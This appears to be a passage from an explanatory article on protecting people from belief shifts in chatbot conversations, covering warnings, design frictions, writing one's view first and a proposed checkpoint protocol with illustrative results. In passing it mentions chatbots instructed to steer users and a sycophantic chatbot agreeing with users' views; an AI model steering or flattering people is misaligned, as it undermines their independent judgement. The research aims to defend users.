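| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message of their own | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no intervention. It didn't differ significantly from the warning that required a reply, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply is worse, nor does it support the idea that a checkpoint works better when people can't skip it. The second model's error rates imply about 13 warnings in 28 turns, four of them at turns where the chatbot had no instruction to steer. Answering that many may have felt like a chore, and the software accepted any text as a reply.

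Following fewer suggestions isn't always an improvement, because some may have been good. The hotel choice is easier to judge because one hotel had both a lower rating and a higher price. Half of the people with no intervention chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable warning.

### Making the chatbot harder to use

Other checkpoints slow people down at every turn of a conversation. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six such "frictions". Their 24 participants, aged 18 to 44, each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power: one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone.

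| Friction | What the user had to do | Rise in sense of ownership (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Work from the model's questions, because it gave no answers | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Manage with one sentence per reply | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
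| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the model's | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys at once to read the reply | 1.00 |

All six frictions made people feel that the writing was more their own than with the ordinary chatbot, but also made the task slower and more demanding. On average, people took longer with each friction than when they wrote alone. In a later memory test, they recalled 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, about 78% of what they had written with Elenchus, and 88% of what they had written alone. User Echo was the only friction that didn't significantly improve recall. Once people had drafted an answer, the model could still give them finished text to adopt.

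Chen and Gero measured workload, time, ownership and memory, but not people's views on the subjects, so we can't tell whether a friction made anyone's opinion of nuclear power change less. A stronger sense of ownership could even make an opinion taken from the chatbot harder to revise, if the person comes to see its argument as her own.

People also adapted to the frictions. When the model could write only one sentence at a time, they took about six turns instead of two. One participant met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the model's earlier replies. A checkpoint that counts words may therefore let people continue without thinking.

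### Writing down one's view first

Drafting an answer before the chatbot replies gives people something to compare its answer with, but doesn't stop them from switching to the chatbot's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

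Writing down their reasons beforehand doesn't prevent people's beliefs from shifting either. Before the conversations about conspiracy theories, every participant explained why they partly believed the theory and partly doubted it, then rated their belief. Those ratings still moved by 12 points or more in most conditions. Because every participant wrote an explanation, the experiments can't show whether ratings would have moved further without one.

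Whether people rate their belief before or after writing out their evidence seems to matter little. In *Just the Facts*, people who rated first moved 10.3 points, and people who rated afterwards moved 10.9. A written record may mainly help people see afterwards how far they have moved and why, instead of relying on memory.

### A checkpoint protocol to test

The following protocol is a proposal that combines steps researchers have mostly studied separately. No published experiment seems to have tested the full combination.

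1. **Record.** Before the first reply, the person writes down a rating from 0 to 100, how sure she is, and her main reasons, somewhere the chatbot can't read. This gives her a figure of her own before the chatbot can anchor her on one. It also gives a sycophantic chatbot less to agree with, at least until her messages reveal her view.
2. **Restate.** After turns 5, 10 and 20, she writes down her current rating and the reason that has done most to change it, without looking at the first record. This separates the effect of new arguments from that of repetition. If her rating has moved and she can't name a reason, she may have been too tired to read closely.
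3. **Check.** At the same turns, a fresh copy of the model examines the chatbot's main factual claims and looks for important evidence it left out. The copy doesn't see her opinion or the rest of the chat, so it has no position of hers to flatter and no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with.
4. **Compare.** At the end, she puts the records side by side and looks up the most influential reason outside the chat. This makes gradual movement visible and guards against checking only within the chatbot's account.

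Suppose a woman's rating for selling her flat starts at 35. At turn 5 it is 60, because the chatbot pointed out that the roof will soon need replacing. At turn 10 it is 75, and she still gives the roof as her reason. She may still be right to sell, but she now knows to question the last 15 points, which came with no new consideration, and she can ask a builder about the roof.

Restating a view could also entrench it. Once Chloe, from the opening example, has written that the roof settles the matter, she may defend that sentence to seem consistent, even to herself. She drifted back after her early jump to 70, but a checkpoint right after the jump might have led her to stay there. Asking for a rating without a reason would give her less to defend, but it would also reveal less about why she moved. Another option is to have her write the best reason against her current view, similar to the experiments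 where people read arguments for both answers.

A trial could randomly assign people to four groups, all with conversations of the same length:

| Group | Before the chat | During the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No interruption |
| 2 | Record | No interruption |
| 3 | Record | Unrelated puzzles at turns 5, 10 and 20 |
| 4 | Record | Restating at turns 5, 10 and 20 |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of recording, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would separate the effect of restating from that of a pause. Group 1 gives no starting rating, so researchers would have to compare final ratings, which takes more participants. The fact-checking step needs a separate comparison to distinguish its effect from that of restating.

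Within each group, the chatbot should argue for a true claim with some people and a false one with others. A control group that chats about something else would show how far each conversation moved people. A useful checkpoint should reduce movement toward false claims more than movement toward true ones, as in the last row of these invented results:

| Result | Movement toward true claims | Movement toward false claims | Difference |
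|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Checkpoint that makes people stubborn | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Checkpoint that helps people judge | 11 | 4 | 7 |

The checkpoint that makes people stubborn halves both the harm from false claims and the benefit from true ones. A study that tested only false claims would show only the drop in harm, so the checkpoint would look like a success.

To test for entrenchment, the researchers could finish by giving everyone who had heard a false claim the same accurate correction. If people in group 4 had moved as far toward the claim as people in group 3 but moved back less after the correction, restating would have made the false belief harder to remove.
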